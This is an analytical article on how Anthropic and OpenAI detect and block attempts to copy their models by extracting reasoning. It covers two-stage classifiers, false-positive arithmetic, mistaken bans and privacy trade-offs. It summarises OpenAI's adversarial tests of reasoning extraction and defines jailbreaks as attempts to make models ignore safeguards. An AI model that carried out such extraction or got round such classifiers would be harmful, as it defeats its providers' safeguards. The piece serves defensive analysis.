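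To measure the false-positive rate, Anthropic needs to know which requests are benign, so it could have people check a sample. If the classifier flagged none of 3,000 randomly chosen benign requests, Anthropic could be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.1%. But a random sample might contain very few requests from the customers most likely to trigger the classifier, so Anthropic would learn little about how often it flags them by mistake.

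### A classifier for one known behaviour

The new system is a supervised classifier, not an anomaly detector. It detects one known behaviour, attempts to extract reasoning, and does not need a baseline for each customer. It can therefore block an extraction attempt in a new account's first request, which an anomaly detector would probably miss because it has no history for comparison. It can also allow unusual but harmless changes in traffic, such as a surge during an online shop's product launch.

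The classifier won't stop someone from copying a model by asking ordinary questions and training on the visible answers. To find that kind of campaign, Anthropic still has to compare accounts and look for groups that behave alike.

If investigators confirm that an unusual group of accounts is copying the model, the group's requests can become labelled examples for the next version of the classifier. In turn, accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifier give investigators a place to start, which Khilar's simulations suggest is valuable.

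### Why two stages cost less

In its work on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards, Anthropic has explained why it uses two stages. *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a classifier that reads both the request and the reply. It cut successful jailbreaks by human testers by more than half, but increased the computation needed by 50%.

Anthropic solved this by checking all traffic with a classifier that needs little compute and sending only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. In the final version, the first classifier is a probe, a small model that takes as input the numbers Claude computes internally while handling the request. Claude computes those numbers anyway, so the probe needs very little extra compute. Anthropic reports that the whole system adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses far fewer requests than its predecessor.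 The October classifier may differ in its details, but the same reasoning applies.

Suppose a service receives a million benign requests:

| | Benign requests | Share of all benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,000,000 | 100% |
| Flagged by the first stage (2%) | 20,000 | 2% |
| Still flagged after the second stage (4% of those) | 800 | 0.08% |

If the expensive classifier adds 50% to the cost of each request it checks, running it on every request adds 50% to the total cost. Running it on 2% of requests adds 1%, plus the small cost of the first stage.

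The first stage can use a low threshold because a false alarm there uses some computing time but doesn't interrupt the customer. A low threshold is important because the second stage never receives the attacks that the first one misses. If the first stage catches 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches about 93%. If a higher threshold meant that the first stage caught only 80%, the system would catch 76%, and even a perfect second stage would raise that only to 80%.

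The 4% in the table applies only to requests the first stage has already flagged. Testing both classifiers on ordinary traffic and multiplying their false-positive rates would probably underestimate the combined rate, because two classifiers that look for the same behaviour probably share many of their mistakes. Suppose the second classifier flags 0.5% of all benign requests. If its errors were independent of the first stage's, the combined rate would be 2% × 0.5%, or 0.01%. If the first stage also flagged every one of those requests, the combined rate would be 0.5%, which is 50 times higher.

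### 0.1% of what?

A false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean 100,000 mistaken blocks a day on a service with 100 million benign requests a day. The newspaper reports don't specify whether Anthropic's figure applies to requests, conversations or accounts. If the 100 million requests belonged to 10 million conversations from 2 million accounts, the same rate would mean 10,000 conversations blocked by mistake if it applied to conversations, or 2,000 accounts if it applied to accounts.

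| What the 0.1% applies to | Wrongly flagged each day |
|---|---|
| Requests | 100,000 requests |
| Conversations | 10,000 conversations |
| Accounts | 2,000 accounts |

If the rate is per request and the errors are random, an account that sends 50 requests a day has about a 5% chance of at least one mistaken block that day. The chance is about 45% for a developer whose coding assistant sends 600. One block matters little if the program can retry, but it could stop an agent halfway through a long task.

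Errors are unlikely to be random, though. The 100,000 blocks might all fall on 1,000 accounts, so that each loses 100 requests a day. Nearly every customer would then be unaffected, but the service might be unusable for those 1,000 accounts.

Anthropic's figures for another safeguard suggest that a tiny share of total traffic can be a large share of one customer's requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model had a safeguard against use in developing rival models. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected about 30% of their requests. This isn't a false-positive rate, because some of them may have been legitimate targets.

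The share of blocks that are mistaken also depends on how much copying there is. Suppose copiers send 3 million extraction requests a day and the classifier catches 90% of them. If it also blocks 100,000 legitimate requests a day, its precision is 2.7 million out of 2.8 million, or 96%. If most copiers then give up and extraction requests fall by 99%, the classifier correctly blocks 27,000 requests a day but still makes 100,000 mistakes, so its precision falls to 21%. Honest customers are blocked as often as before, but they now account for most of the blocks. A company that has driven copiers away might therefore reconsider its threshold, although a more lenient one could bring them back.

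### OpenAI's November defences

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in July 2026 that technology could help solve the distillation problem, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). On November 20, OpenAI described its own defences in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which, like Anthropic's, concentrate on reasoning.

Some of the defences work on single requests. OpenAI trains its models to refuse to reveal their reasoning but still explain their answers when a customer has a legitimate reason to ask. Classifiers check incoming requests for extraction attempts and also check the model's output, including data it passes to other software.

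The API also limits where a program can reuse reasoning. GPT-6.2, released in November, ties each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If a program edits an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that followed. Unlike a classifier, this limit doesn't require a threshold or an estimate of anyone's intentions.

Other defences look for coordinated campaigns. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI combines signals from requests and accounts, then acts against a whole network once it confirms a violation. OpenAI has acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week this year. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the pace rose significantly over the summer.

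The method behind OpenAI's main results is clearer than Anthropic's. OpenAI used six AI models as attackers that adapted to the target's responses, and measured how often they recovered protected reasoning.

| Reasoning that the attackers tried to recover | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

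This is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and real copiers may think of methods that its attackers didn't. A low success rate also doesn't stop someone who can keep trying. If each try independently had a 0.2% chance of success, an attacker with 1,000 tries would have about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI still needs to find the accounts that keep trying.

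The test measures missed attacks, not false alarms. A model that refused every request would have scored 0% in both rows.

OpenAI also tested how much the hidden reasoning helps a copier. It trained two copies of a student model on another model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy learned from the exact reasoning, and the other from what customers normally see, including summaries of the reasoning. After the first round of training, the copy trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests. After further training, it did better only when both copies could use the largest amount of computing tested, and did worse when they had less. Hiding the reasoning probably makes copying harder, but this study only modestly supports restrictions that inconvenience many customers.

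### Customers who resemble copiers

Researchers who evaluate models are among the customers most likely to trigger a false alarm. They send hundreds of questions in a fixed format, often ask the model to show its steps, and may have it grade the answers. DeepSeek's campaign used similar requests, and one of Khilar's detectors wrongly flagged legitimate maths evaluations as copying.

Security researchers are even harder to tell apart from copiers, since testing a safeguard means trying to defeat it. According to The Tribune, independent researchers told OpenAI about weaknesses in how it protected reasoning, and OpenAI confirmed the weaknesses. A classifier that blocked their tests would have been technically correct, but OpenAI might not have learned about the weaknesses as early. Exempting approved researchers would help, provided that copiers can't easily pose as researchers. AI News' *Anthropic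 Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* lists security-research programmes, educational accounts and startups as routes that need stricter verification.

Companies that generate synthetic data are another group likely to be blocked by mistake. A bank might ask a model for 50,000 invented customer complaints to test its software without exposing real customers' details. The requests come in bulk, follow a template and concern one narrow subject. A classifier for reasoning extraction should allow them if the bank wants only the complaints, but they look more suspicious if the bank also asks the model to explain why each complaint is realistic.

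Anthropic had planned to weaken Fable 5's answers, without telling users, when their requests appeared to concern the development of frontier language models. Critics objected that this could spoil academic tests, since a researcher might publish a low score without knowing that the safeguard had caused it. Their objection helped to change the plan, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic changed course a day after the announcement. It now tells affected users that it is moving them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Telling users also makes mistakes easier to find. When a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", a safety filter visibly moved the request to the older model. The filter had stopped doing so by the time the article came out.

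Limits in the API can affect customers whose requests never look suspicious. Claude's API, like OpenAI's, can drop reasoning when a program has edited earlier messages, for example to shorten a long conversation. The API reports which parts it dropped, but Anthropic says the model may then produce significantly more output, which the customer pays for. Anthropic advises developers to change their programs rather than rely on the API dropping reasoning in the long term.

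In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, the developer O'Shei (2026) objects to the restrictions more generally, arguing that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them because an agent's reasoning often gives the first sign that it has stopped following instructions. Losing that sign is a real drawback, especially with agents that can delete data or spend money. But OpenAI's customers normally receive a summary of the reasoning and a record of the tools the model used, so they still have some warning. How much warning they have depends largely on how often the summary leaves out the sign of trouble, which OpenAI's security tests don't measure.

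### Shared addresses and time zones

Some customers come under suspicion because of how they connect. The NSA, CISA and FBI warn that copiers use third-party aggregators, services that offer many companies' models through one API and automatically obscure who sent each request. An honest startup may use the same aggregator to compare prices. A university or a company's private network may also send thousands of people's requests from a single address, so an AI company that blocks the address blocks all of them.

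Location is also a weak clue, which is a problem for systems like the one Anthropic built to find resellers partly by time zone. Beijing shares its time zone with Singapore, Taiwan, the Philippines and Western Australia. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to copiers. If 800 of those copiers and 40,000 honest customers appear to be in that time zone, only about 2% of the accounts that a time-zone rule flags would belong to copiers. The rule's mistakes also fall entirely on people in one region, and a copier can avoid the rule by changing a computer's clock settings.

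Time zones can still help investigators after they have found a suspicious group. If 300 accounts share payment cards and all list Brazil as their location but are active during Beijing office hours, the mismatch is useful evidence. It would be much weaker evidence for a single account, whose owner might just work at night.

### Bans, appeals and identity checks

An account ban does more harm than a blocked request, so the company should require stronger evidence for it. Repeated blocks seem to provide that evidence. For example, an account might be restricted after five blocked requests in a day. If false positives were random and occurred at a rate of 0.1%, an honest customer who sent 100 requests that day would have less than a one in ten million chance of reaching five blocks.

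But an evaluator sends similar questions over and over. If the classifier wrongly flags 10% of the questions in a test, the evaluator will reach five blocks after about 50 questions and look like a persistent abuser. The evaluator might also have to pay for the blocked requests. A company can reduce this risk by counting similar requests as one piece of evidence and having a person review the account before banning it.

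Successful appeals reveal some mistaken bans, but they are a poor measure of the total. Suppose a company bans 20,000 accounts, 200 of them wrongly. If only 60 of those 200 customers appeal and 50 succeed, the company reverses 0.25% of its bans, although 1% were mistaken. The customers who didn't appeal may have moved to a competitor or not known that they could appeal. Some copiers will also appeal, and a few may win with false documents. Reviewing a random sample of banned accounts, whether or not their owners appealed, would be a better check.

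OpenAI shares its indicators with other model providers, so a customer whose payment card it wrongly links to a campaign could have trouble with those providers too. If OpenAI later restores the customer's account, it also needs to tell everyone who received the indicator.

Identity checks could prevent some mistaken bans by letting customers prove they are real. OpenAI tightened its controls on new accounts after the summer campaign. But checking everyone delays honest customers and shuts out people without an accepted document. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher who testified to the US Senate in April, describes a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use. The most determined copiers can also get past universal checks by buying fake documents or hiring applicants on the grey market. It seems better to ask for proof of identity only when other signals have raised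 doubts.

Anthropic loses money when it turns customers away. It has acknowledged giving up significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks, according to The Tribune. Losing revenue gives it a reason to avoid false positives, but a weak one when the customer is small, because one student's subscription is worth very little to the company compared with stopping a large campaign.

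### Reading and linking requests

In February, Anthropic explained that it had traced campaigns through network addresses and request metadata. A user on X responded that Anthropic seemed able to identify its anonymous users quite easily, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude*. The concern is reasonable, because the same methods that connect 300 fraudulent accounts could connect a journalist's work and private accounts.

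The companies link accounts mainly because a copying campaign may not be visible in any single request. Reading requests one at a time is less intrusive in some ways, because a classifier can examine a request and keep no record of it unless it raises an alert. To find coordinated accounts, the company also has to store information about honest customers, since it doesn't yet know which accounts are coordinated.

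The storage period limits what the company can detect. If it deletes requests after seven days, it never has more than 350 from an account that sends 50 a day, far fewer than the 1,500 in each window of Liu and colleagues' main tests. Longer storage improves detection but increases the harm from a leak or misuse of the data. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a data retention requirement, which Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* lists among the model's safety measures. Such a requirement is a particular problem for customers who handle medical or legal records, since some may have promised their clients not to let outside companies keep the data.

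A company could delete the text of each request and keep only the time, the account, the client software and an embedding. The distribution tests described earlier need only the embeddings. But embeddings still reveal something about a request's subject, and investigators could no longer check the text to confirm an alert, which could lead to more mistaken bans.

With Clio, a tool introduced in December 2024, Anthropic can look for patterns without having staff read individual conversations. Claude summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details. Clio then groups summaries with similar meanings, and Claude briefly describes each group. Analysts see these descriptions only for groups above a minimum size. If 400 accounts all asked for graded solutions to similar programming problems, an analyst might see a description of the group but not who sent the requests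 or what each one contained.

Anthropic used its Clio tool to find a network of accounts that generated spam for search engines, although no single conversation clearly broke its rules. It also used Clio to find harmless conversations that its safety classifiers had flagged, such as questions about combat in the game Dungeons & Dragons. This second use could be especially helpful with the October classifier. If a large group of flagged requests came from university maths tests, Anthropic could correct the classifier without waiting for each researcher to appeal.

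The privacy protection has limits. A model can leave a private detail in a summary by mistake, and the minimum group size can hide a small campaign. Once analysts find a suspicious group, they have to identify its accounts before they can act, which removes some of the anonymity. The company can still restrict that step to a few investigators and log each use. No one would then need to read most customers' conversations.
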